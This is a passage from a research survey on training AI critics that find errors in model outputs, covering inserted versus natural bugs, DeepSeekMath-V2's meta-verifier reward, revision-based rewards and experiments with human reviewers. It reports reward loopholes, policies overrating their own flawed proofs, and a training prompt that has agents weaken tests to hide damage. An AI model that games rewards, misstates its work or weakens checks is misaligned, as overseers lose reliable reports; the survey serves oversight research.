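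Other methods run the code but use no opponent. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) makes one small change to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and keeps the result only if it fails a hidden test. This gave 7,358 bugs across 726 programming problems. To prove that a program is faulty, the model has to give an input for which the program returns the wrong result. Half the training programs are correct, since a model trained only on faulty ones could learn to call every program faulty.

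Small changes like these are certain to be errors, but programmers and language models may rarely make them. Researchers who train software agents to repair bugs have tried more realistic sources, which could also supply training data for critics. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model to reverse real bug fixes by turning the corrected file back into the faulty one. The model sees the whole file and has to choose where to put the bug. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) object to deliberate bugs altogether. In *BugPilot*, they ask a software agent to add a feature and keep the cases where it accidentally breaks existing tests. Repair agents trained on 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than agents trained on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses a prompt that has an agent delete whole files or chunks of code and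 then remove or weaken the tests that would reveal the damage. Repairing such code may be good practice for an agent, but a critic needs examples of code that looks finished and is subtly wrong.

### Transfer to natural errors

*World Models in Words* (2026) directly compares inserted and natural errors. It trains a vision-language model to prefer a valid account of a physical process to an invalid one. The table lists this result with tests of critics and detectors trained at least partly on inserted errors. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high.

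| Work | Natural errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Bugs in ChatGPT answers that a rater had already reported | Higher precision and recall than a ChatGPT with similar training |
| Mishra and colleagues | Errors that students marked in model-written passages | Average F1 of 48.1 and 47.2 on outputs from two models; 34.2 and 42.5 for prompted GPT-4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Steps in ProcessBench that people labelled | Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% |
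| Pahwa and colleagues | 172 security advisories | Found 23; the same model found 7 without training |
| Lin and colleagues | False claims that experts marked in authentic peer reviews | Found all of them |
| *World Models in Words* | Invalid accounts that the model itself had written | 71% correct, against 79% on inserted errors |

Training on inserted errors can clearly help with natural ones, but several of these results need qualification. FAVA was given five Wikipedia passages, while prompted GPT-4 was given none. ChatGPT with similar passages still did worse than FAVA, so the passages alone don't explain FAVA's advantage. The perfect score on peer reviews measures only recall, so a detector that flags almost everything would also achieve it. The security advisories describe weaknesses in existing software, so they don't test whether the critic finds the errors that a language model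 makes.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, training made the critic better at both catching faulty steps and accepting correct ones on PRM800K, another set of solutions with human labels. On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning, the share of faulty steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. Its average recall across faulty and correct steps still rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because it accepted more of the correct steps. Before this training, the critic had already learned from about 21,800 critiques that agreed with human labels of natural steps, so the experiment does not show what inserted errors could achieve by themselves.

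A detector can also learn to recognize who wrote a text instead of whether it is true. In the training data of *Lost in Speech* (2026), people wrote all the true articles and a language model wrote all the false ones. The study tested the effect of style by having a model rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles without changing the facts. One detector wrongly flagged 35% of the human-written truthful articles and all of the rewritten ones. Another flagged 59% of the rewritten articles, compared with 89% of inserted falsehoods, so it had also learned something about truth. CriticGPT's training data have the reverse risk, because people edited programs that a model had written. The discriminators that McAleese and colleagues trained also served as a test for obvious signs of editing, and small models struggled with it. Larger models did better, either because they understood the bugs or noticed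 subtler signs of editing.

Natural errors can also differ in structure from inserted ones. *HAD* (2025), a detector trained mainly on inserted errors, can mark only one wrong passage in each text, but real outputs often contain several, which may overlap. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who argue that inserted errors differ fundamentally from the real hallucinations of translation systems, which can be completely unrelated to the source text.

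Inserted errors may fail to teach self-correction even when they closely match natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they inserted faulty steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

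The researchers based the inserted multiplication errors on mistakes that such models make, then checked how well they matched real ones. They collected 100 faulty solutions from each model and generated 10,000 inserted errors for the first wrong step in each solution. In 95% to 99% of cases, at least one of these was identical to the model's actual mistake. But one model recognized 83% of inserted errors and only 20% of natural ones. Another recognized 100% of inserted errors and 78% of natural ones in multiplication, but 94% and 8% in Sudoku.

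Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context. A model makes a mistake where it assigns a high probability to the wrong step, so it may accept the same step when it checks the work. An inserted error usually appears where the model would have been right. The models in this experiment were small and checked solutions as they wrote them, so a separate, larger critic may do better. But CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same trained model, and Pahwa and colleagues warn that when the models writing and reviewing code come from the same family, their errors tend to coincide. Such a critic could have excellent recall on inserted errors and still miss the mistakes it would have made itself.

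## Training experiments with expert scores and checks on the critique itself

A developer can ask experts to score answers that a policy wrote, then reward the critic when its own score matches theirs. This avoids the mismatch between inserted and natural errors, because any errors in the answers are the policy's own. Scoring an answer also takes an expert less time than describing every error in it.

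The weakness of training on expert scores is that a score doesn't identify the error behind it. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and an expert gives it 0 out of 1. A critic that also scores the proof 0 earns full reward whether it cites the division or a sign mistake that doesn't exist, so training reinforces both critiques equally.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found a related problem with critics trained by imitation. They collected about 10,000 critiques of mathematics solutions, kept only those with correct verdicts, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate them. On problems from AIME 2025, an American contest with numerical answers, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model used these critiques to revise its solutions, it solved 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.4% without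 any critique. Tang and colleagues report that the critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and that their advice was vague even when they located the error. About 86% of the original model's solutions were wrong, so unless the test set was balanced, a critic that rejected every solution would have scored above 80.6%.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards its critic

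Shao and colleagues tried to close this loophole in DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. They gathered 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a DeepSeek model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. After listing a proof's problems, the critic gives its own score s′. If the expert's score is s, the critic's reward is:

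R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The critic earns 1 for matching the expert score, 0.5 for missing it by half a point, and 0 for missing it by a full point. A second factor, R_format, requires the critic to write both a list of problems and a score, but doesn't check whether the listed problems are real.

Mathematicians therefore rated the critiques as well, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings. A critique gets 0 if every error it reports is unfounded. It gets 0.5 if only some are unfounded, if it describes the errors inaccurately, or if its score doesn't follow from them. Otherwise it gets 1. The critic's full reward is R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows the reward for critiques of a proof that the expert scored 0, assuming that the format is correct and the meta-verifier follows the rating rules.

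| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a real fatal error; scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a real fatal error and an invented one; scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented error; scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no errors; scores the proof 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from an unusual rule that the meta-verifier must accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The meta-verifier therefore checks only for false alarms and leaves missed errors to R_score, which penalizes them only if they change the score. If a proof has three fatal errors, a critic that names one of them and scores the proof 0 still earns full reward. Its critique is enough to decide whether to accept the proof, but it doesn't tell the reader everything that is wrong.

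With the new reward, the average rating of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced both ratings, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more accurate. Mathematicians' ratings of critiques from before and after this training would help settle this, but Shao and colleagues don't report any. The averages may also hide some false alarms, because critiques that report no errors automatically pass the check for invented errors.

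The critic then supplies the reward for a policy that writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked this policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24. A policy that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

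### Replacing the experts' labels

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and its proofs took experts longer to score. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the scoring:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports errors m times. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. A program looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof receives that score. If none of the n critiques contains a valid error, the proof receives a 1. In all other cases, the proof is discarded or sent to an expert.

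Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, and three critiques score a proof 0 while five score it 1. Each negative critique is checked five times and counts as confirmed if at least three checks support it. If at least two negative critiques are confirmed, the proof is labelled 0, even though most critiques approved it. If only one is confirmed, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded. If none is confirmed, the proof is labelled 1.

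This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no figure. The method assumes that checking a named error is easier than finding it, and they say that checking is also easier for models to learn.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) labelled the steps of mathematics solutions by majority vote. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked each step 16 times, and the more common verdict became the label. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Critics trained on the majority-vote labels were also better at finding the first faulty step in a solution than critics trained on single checks.

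The voted labels even produced slightly better critics than labels from a model that was given the correct final answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that this model tended to approve flawed steps when the solution reached the right answer and reject sound steps when it did not.

A majority vote removes occasional false alarms, but it also discards real errors that only a few checks notice. If each check independently notices a subtle error 40% of the time, a majority of 16 checks will notice it only 14% of the time. The DeepSeek procedure lets a few critiques overrule the rest and relies on the meta-verifier to remove false alarms. But if no critique mentions an error, the procedure labels the proof 1, and the critic learns to approve it. Scaling experiments could test whether such a loop can keep critics ahead of improving policies.

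### Checking critiques against expert annotations

A meta-verifier has an easier job if it can see what an expert found. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked experts to annotate 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The experts marked the first fatal error, any minor errors before it, and the reasons. A language model then compared each critique with these annotations and gave it one of four scores:

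- 1 if the critique correctly accepts a sound proof, or finds all the relevant errors in a flawed one without a significant false alarm.
- 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few false alarms.
- 0.5 if it correctly rejects the proof but gives the wrong main reason or matches the annotations poorly.
- 0 if its verdict is wrong.

Similar rules apply to proofs with only minor errors. The model's scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Kong and colleagues used these scores to test existing models and to train a critic. The reward is more lenient than DeepSeek's, since a critic that rejects a bad proof for an invented reason still earns half the reward. Unlike DeepSeek's check, it can also penalize the critic for finding an error that the experts overlooked.

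In the tests, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but its score on them fell to 55.1 when its reasons also counted. It earned about three quarters of the available credit for each correct rejection, on average. Critiques lose credit for missing errors as well as for inventing them, so the 18-point drop is not the share of proofs in which it invented errors.

Kong and colleagues also tested each part of their training method on 94 held-out proofs. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct, regardless of the critic's reasons. Each row from the third on adds a component to the one above.

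| Critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| More expert-annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| About 1,200 repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Acceptance only if all 8 passes accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Rewarding the critic's reasons helped it reject flawed proofs, but the gain of 4.8 points amounts to fewer than five proofs. Adding repaired proofs to the training data made a much larger difference. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, so the critic had learned to reject too many sound ones. Kong and colleagues had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, then used the repaired versions as examples of sound proofs.

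### Repeated passes

The last row of the table shows the effect of a rule that Kong and colleagues call pessimistic verification. The critic reviews a proof eight times, and a single rejection is enough to reject it. If the passes were independent, a critic that catches a flaw 40% of the time would miss it in all eight passes with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The rule would also produce many more false alarms. A critic that wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time would reject it at least once in eight passes with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

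Going from one pass to eight lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4% and raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%. Both changes would have been far larger if the passes were independent and all proofs of the same kind, sound or flawed, had the same chance of being accepted. Only 0.814⁸, or 19%, of sound proofs would then have survived all eight passes, and practically all flawed proofs would have been rejected.

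Real passes are not independent because the same model, with the same knowledge and tendencies, checks the same proof each time. If it has not learned that a theorem requires a certain condition, it is likely to miss the omission of that condition on every pass. Repeated passes therefore help mainly with errors that the model catches only some of the time. The model can also repeat the same unfair objection. In the main test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious error.

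*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used repeated passes without training a critic. The system, first published in July 2025, prompts an existing model to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The same model then writes a "bug report" on its solution, quoting the relevant passage for each issue and classifying the issue as a critical error or a gap in the justification. An optional second review removes unfounded issues, the model revises its solution, and the cycle repeats until the solution passes five checks or the system gives up.

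With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems from 2025. When an outside group had each model choose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy was only 21% to 38%. The comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, because the system also lets the model reason for longer and revise many times. Huang and Yang observed that the critic seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged trivial gaps, but they didn't measure how often. False alarms matter less here than in automatic labelling, because the model can respond to one by explaining the step more clearly.

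DeepSeekMath-V2 uses more repetition, revising a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds in its most intensive search and stopping early if one passes 64 checks. If each check independently had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, only about 4% of sound proofs would pass all 64. Mathematicians judged its proofs of 20 of 24 competition problems fully correct, and Shao and colleagues report that all 20 problems had proofs that passed every check. For the other four, the model usually identified real faults in its own work. These results are better evidence of the critic's accuracy than the meta-verifier's ratings, but they come from a small set of problems and from proofs that the system had revised to pass the critic's checks.

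### Critics rewarded for successful revisions

Another way to judge a critique is to see whether it helps a model correct its answer. *RL4F* (2023), an early example, trains a critic first on human-written critiques and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how well GPT-3 does the task when given the critique. Nobody has to rate the critiques in the second stage, but the developer needs some way to score the revised answers.

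Computer programs are well suited to this because tests can score them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used a Qwen2.5 coding model both as the policy and as the starting point for the critic. The critic first learned to imitate critiques written with the help of test results. It then reviewed programs without seeing test results, and the unchanged policy revised them. The critic earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test. The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The middle column shows how well the critic tells passing programs from failing ones.

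| Critic | F1 of verdicts | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.88 |
| Untrained | 61.19 | 8.36 |
| After imitation | 68.55 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.10 | 11.76 |

Imitation improved the verdicts but didn't increase the number of problems solved. Reinforcement learning barely changed the verdicts, but the revisions succeeded much more often. The gains over no critique were smaller on two easier sets of programming problems, at 2.7 and 1.0 percentage points.

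Tang and colleagues trained a mathematics critic with both kinds of reward. It earns one point for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a wrong solution, it also earns the fraction of eight revisions that reach the right answer. With the verdict reward alone, the Qwen model solved 18.5% of the AIME 2025 problems after revision. Further training with both rewards raised this to 21.2%, compared with 19.6% for further training with the verdict reward alone. Even without the revision reward, reinforcement learning on verdicts produced more useful critiques than imitation had.

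A revision can succeed even if the critique didn't locate the error. Suppose a program fails because its loop stops one item too early, and the critic recommends a different algorithm. If the policy writes a new program that passes, the critic earns full reward without mentioning the loop. Some of the critiques that Xie and colleagues used for imitation encouraged this, because the prompts that produced them suggested starting again whenever a program failed completely. Revisions guided by their final critic were also less similar to the original programs than those guided by the untrained critic (average similarity 0.313 versus 0.482). The critic may have found deeper problems or learned that rewriting works better than repair.

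A critique can also help by giving away part of the solution. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked this from their first-stage training data, but a reward for successful revisions favors such critiques. The reward also may not penalize false comments if the policy ignores them or fixes the real error anyway. A critique that identifies the exact bug gets no reward if the policy can't fix it.

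Locating errors therefore needs its own test. Tang and colleagues had their critics find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. Their Qwen critic scored 68.0, up from 49.7 before training, although it was trained without labels for individual steps. They don't report separate scores for critics trained with and without the revision reward, so the improvement could have come entirely from learning to give correct verdicts.

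## Controlled experiments with raters: do critiques help people find more errors?

A critique that helps a model revise its answer may still be of little use to a person. The rater may already have found the error, may ignore the critique, or may stop searching after reading it. To test whether critiques help, researchers give them to only some raters and compare the errors that each group finds.

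### Flaws in summaries

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and wrote down as many different flaws in the summary as they could. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. These were longer than the critic's training passages, because the researchers wanted assistance to have a larger effect. Each question came with three summaries:

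- one by the same model that served as the critic
- one by a person who tried to answer well
- one by the same person with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect

Six raters who had not seen the passage before covered the six combinations, with and without help. Each rater with help saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it. No rater had a time limit.

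Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. They copied most of these flaws from the critic and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. Reports of minor flaws and omissions increased the most, but raters also reported more major and critical flaws.

A longer list of errors is weak evidence that critiques help, because a rater who sees eight suggestions may accept some that are false. The planted flaw is a better test because accepting false suggestions could not improve the result. The person who wrote each misleading summary had described its flaw in advance, and later checked whether the other raters had found it. The writer also judged whether the raters' other critiques were valid. The margins in the table are one standard error.

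| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The 18-point gain on the planted flaw is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Raters with help still missed the flaw more than half the time. The gain in valid and novel critiques is too small to distinguish from chance. Raters wrote more critiques, and the share that were valid stayed level, so the number of invalid critiques must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary by these figures.

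An earlier trial varied the number of critiques. Raters found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Saunders and colleagues also tried adding supporting quotations to the critiques, with buttons that jumped to the relevant place in the text. This saved a little under a minute but did not change the number of flaws found. Highlighting words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

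The task was fairly easy for people, which left limited room for improvement. The critic had also learned from critiques written by the same pool of raters, so Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as making those raters more careful. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a critic can help with errors that raters lack the knowledge to find.

### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues chose a harder task, reviewing programs that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers were contractors who also rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years of Python experience. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult reference manuals. In the assisted condition, they started from CriticGPT's comments, which they kept or deleted more often than they edited them or added their own. Other contractors then compared the finished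 reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors working alone, and judges preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people made fewer comments. They also mention that some bugs were difficult and that contractors lacked some relevant knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

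On natural bugs, which an earlier rater had already caught, the preferences were less one-sided:

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or an unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1 |
| Person with CriticGPT or an unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8 |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8 |

For the second result, OpenAI's announcement reported that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is a preference rate, meaning that in 100 comparisons, judges would favor the assisted review about 60 times and the unassisted one about 40 times, with ties counting as half for each side. If CriticGPT made no difference, the rate would be 50%. The figure doesn't measure how many more bugs the assisted contractors found or how much better their reviews were.

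The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as these. For the assisted reviews, one would run from about 56% to 65%, so the preference is still unlikely to be due to chance. But McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects preference rates, which can make a model's critiques look better than they are.

A more direct measure is whether judges thought a review had missed any clear and severe problem. By this measure, contractors using CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. Their assisted reviews were more precise than CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks.

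### When a draft review replaces the search

A critic can also change where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs containing a total of 48 flaws that the researchers had inserted. They analyzed 24 reviews that developers started from nothing, 24 that started from a review by GPT-4, and 24 that started from an ideal review listing exactly the inserted flaws. The researchers presented the ideal review as automatically generated.

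| | No draft | GPT-4 review | Ideal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted flaws found | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With GPT-4's draft reviews, developers reported about 50% more issues but did not find more of the inserted flaws. The drafts identified 42% of these flaws on average. Developers kept most of GPT-4's points and found hardly any further inserted flaws. If they had found half of the flaws it missed, they would have reached about 71%. For example, GPT-4 missed a bug in a number-conversion program that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

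The extra issues were also less serious. Two developers who had not taken part rated severity from 1 to 3. The inserted flaws averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. Counting issues, as Saunders and colleagues did in their first measure, would have made GPT-4's help look valuable.

Although the medians were equal, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Using a statistical model that accounts for experience, program and type of flaw, Tufano and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's review left the odds of finding a given flaw almost unchanged, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to twice the odds. Most of the inserted flaws concerned structure, documentation and other aspects of maintenance. Only 22% of the flaws in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs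 made the program behave wrongly.

Even the ideal review didn't save time. Tufano and colleagues explain that developers had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. The developers may also have spent time searching for more issues, since they reported 9.6 on average and their drafts contained only about four. The researchers suggest showing the automatic review only after a person has submitted their own comments, which would preserve independent search, but they didn't test this.

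The results of the three experiments are easier to reconcile if people partly rely on the critic's search instead of doing their own. An assisted reviewer then finds roughly what the critic finds, which helps only if the critic finds more than the reviewer would alone. In the code review experiment, GPT-4's draft reviews covered 42% of the inserted flaws and unaided developers found about half, so relying on the draft brought no gain. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors, and contractors who used it wrote more comprehensive reviews. In the summary experiment, unaided raters found the planted flaw only 27% of the time, so even an imperfect critic could help.

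If this explanation is right, a stronger critic could have produced a gain in the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, which used GPT-4. Much stronger models are now available, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests code review agents on bug detection, still cites the experiment's findings as a reason not to trust automatic reviews too much.

### Starting from machine-marked translations

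Translation researchers have studied assisted raters in more detail, because they can count every mark that an annotator keeps, deletes or adds. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) developed a method in which an annotator marks each error span in a translation as minor or major and then scores the translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark the errors first. Professional translators then corrected GPT-4's marks on English-to-German translations and scored each segment out of 100. Segments averaged 18 words.

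| | Unaided | Starting from GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s |
| Time per error span | 71 s | 31 s |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |

GPT-4 alone marked 1.51 spans per segment, so its marks account for most of the increase. Zouhar and colleagues emphasize that time per error span fell by more than half. But time per segment fell by only about 10%, so most of the drop per span comes from dividing similar working time by many more marks. The extra marks alone don't show that annotators found more real errors, since they may have accepted marks they would not have made themselves. The critic was meant to mark too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark takes less effort than searching the whole translation for a missed error.

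Zouhar and colleagues also inserted errors that the critic deliberately left unmarked. In one example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ends with the words "squirrels are never". Annotators marked the garbled part 56% of the time when they worked unaided and 71% when they started from GPT-4's marks. Unlike GPT-4's reviews of code, the marks did not seem to distract people from other errors. But the inserted errors were blatant, and annotators who had help did worse at scoring. They scored the original translation above the garbled version in 76% of pairs, compared with 86% for unaided annotators.

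How much a critic adds also depends on how thorough people are without it. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, worked with professional translators who regularly mark errors under a more detailed scheme that also records the type of error. Their critics were a prompted GPT-4 and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on earlier annotations. Unaided translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as these critics. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, which used translations from the same 2023 competition, GPT-4 instead marked more than three times as many errors as the unaided annotators.

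The translators in Riley and colleagues' study left a little under half of the machine's marks unchanged and added roughly two new marks for every one they received. To see whether starting from machine marks improved the result, the researchers compared it with a standard made up of marks that one person had made and that the same person or another had then reviewed. The table shows how often an annotator's marks agreed with this standard about which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

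| Translation | Who reviewed the standard | Unaided | Starting from machine marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Same person | 0.528 | 0.530 |
| Chinese to English | Another person | 0.530 | 0.552 |
| English to German | Same person | 0.598 | 0.632 |
| English to German | Another person | 0.579 | 0.630 |

Agreement rose in all four comparisons, though one gain was negligible. Correcting machine marks also took 2% to 12% less time than starting from nothing. But some of the benefit may come from having any draft to correct. When annotators corrected another person's marks, agreement with the self-reviewed standard rose to 0.553 for Chinese to English and 0.641 for English to German, both higher than with machine marks. A human draft takes a second annotator's time, however, so using machine marks may still be more efficient.

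This design compares help from a critic with help from a person, which avoids one weakness of the summary and code experiments. But the standard still consists of human judgements, so if a critic finds an error that every human annotator missed, agreement with the standard can fall even though the assisted annotation is more accurate.

### Choosing between two answers

Reward models usually learn from raters' choices between answers, so a critic that helps people list errors may not improve the training data unless it also changes which answer they choose. Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques brought a single rater's choices closer to the combined judgement of five unassisted people, which they treated as correct. Critiques written by people led to a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been chance.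 Raters chose faster with help. Measuring accuracy took so much labeling that the researchers switched to counting flaws.

McAleese and colleagues had a better standard of correctness in their experiment with programming contest problems, because tests determined which solution worked. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution from each pair. They were slightly more accurate with critiques, but the difference was not significant.

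The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, so critiques had plenty of room to help. But the critic, used once per solution, didn't help much on errors that were hard for people to find. It was an early version of about GPT-4's size, without the search that the finished CriticGPT uses, so the experiment doesn't rule out that critiques can help with this kind of choice.

Critiques may help raters less with choosing between two answers than with listing flaws, because a rater who is choosing sees complaints about both answers. In the contest experiment, one solution passed every test, so any report of a serious bug in it was probably false. If the critic also missed the real bug in the other solution, its comments could lead the rater to choose the wrong one. Critiques help with a choice only if the rater can tell which complaint is true, or at least which is more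 serious. When raters only list flaws, a true comment counts in the critic's favor regardless of what the critic reports about another answer.

### From assisted ratings to a trained policy

When Saunders and colleagues showed raters critiques of model-written summaries, the raters reported a flaw in 78% of the summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But lower ratings don't necessarily produce a different policy. If critiques lowered the score of every answer by 0.7, the predicted preferences would stay the same, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference r_A − r_B. To improve the training signal, critiques have to lower the scores of bad answers more than those of good ones.

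Critiques could also introduce a new bias. Zouhar and colleagues found that both GPT-4's own marks and the human scores based on them ranked GPT-4 as the best translation system. They warn that their method may favor systems built on the same model as the critic. GPT-4 may have been the best system, so the ranking alone doesn't prove a bias. But if a critic misses the same errors that the policy makes, it could lead raters to reward them. Starting from GPT-4's marks also raised the correlation between annotators' scores from 0.376 to 0.533. Higher agreement is useful if the marks are right, but it could also mean that annotators are making the same mistakes.

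None of these experiments trained a policy on assisted ratings and compared it with one trained on unassisted ratings. Saunders and colleagues left that as a next step. A fair comparison would need two sets of ratings for the same kinds of prompts, and a test of the final policies that doesn't depend on the critic. It would also take more than 8,000 hours of reviewing for each policy, assuming 10,000 code reviews at about 50 minutes each.

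## Measurements of false alarms: how often critics report errors that do not exist

McAleese and colleagues include CriticGPT's critique of two short, human-written Python functions that encrypt and decrypt a string. CriticGPT warned that the program imports its encryption library as `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`, and that it discards the authentication tag, a short code that shows whether someone has altered the encrypted message. The paper says that at least one of these comments is a hallucinated bug, but it doesn't say which.

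The comment about the tag is right, because the program never checks the tag. The comment about the name is at least partly false, since `Crypto` is the library's normal name and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate edition. But there is some truth in it, because an older, insecure library is also named `Crypto`. A rater would have to know the library well to judge the comment about the name.

### Ways a comment can be wrong

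*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits critiques into single comments. Each comment gives the location of a flaw, a description of it, the criterion it violates, its severity and a suggested revision. Any of these parts can be wrong, and human annotators weighted each kind of fault from 1 to 5. The invented examples in the table concern a program whose loop skips the last item in a list.

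| Fault in the comment | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| There is no flaw at that place | 5 | Reports a bug in a correct line |
| Wrong description | 4 | Claims that the loop never ends |
| Suggestion is unreasonable or adds an error | 4 | Recommends a change that makes the loop run past the end of the list |
| Wrong criterion | 2 | Treats the bug as a matter of readability |
| Wrong severity | 1 | Calls the bug negligible |
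| Suggestion is reasonable but doesn't help | 1 | Recommends adding a note that explains the loop |

A critique's penalty is the sum of its comments' weights, and a correct comment has weight 0. Missed errors add nothing to the penalty, so an empty critique gets a perfect total of 0. Nitpicks have no separate category. A comment about a trivial flaw counts as correct if it describes the flaw accurately, calls it trivial and suggests a useful change.

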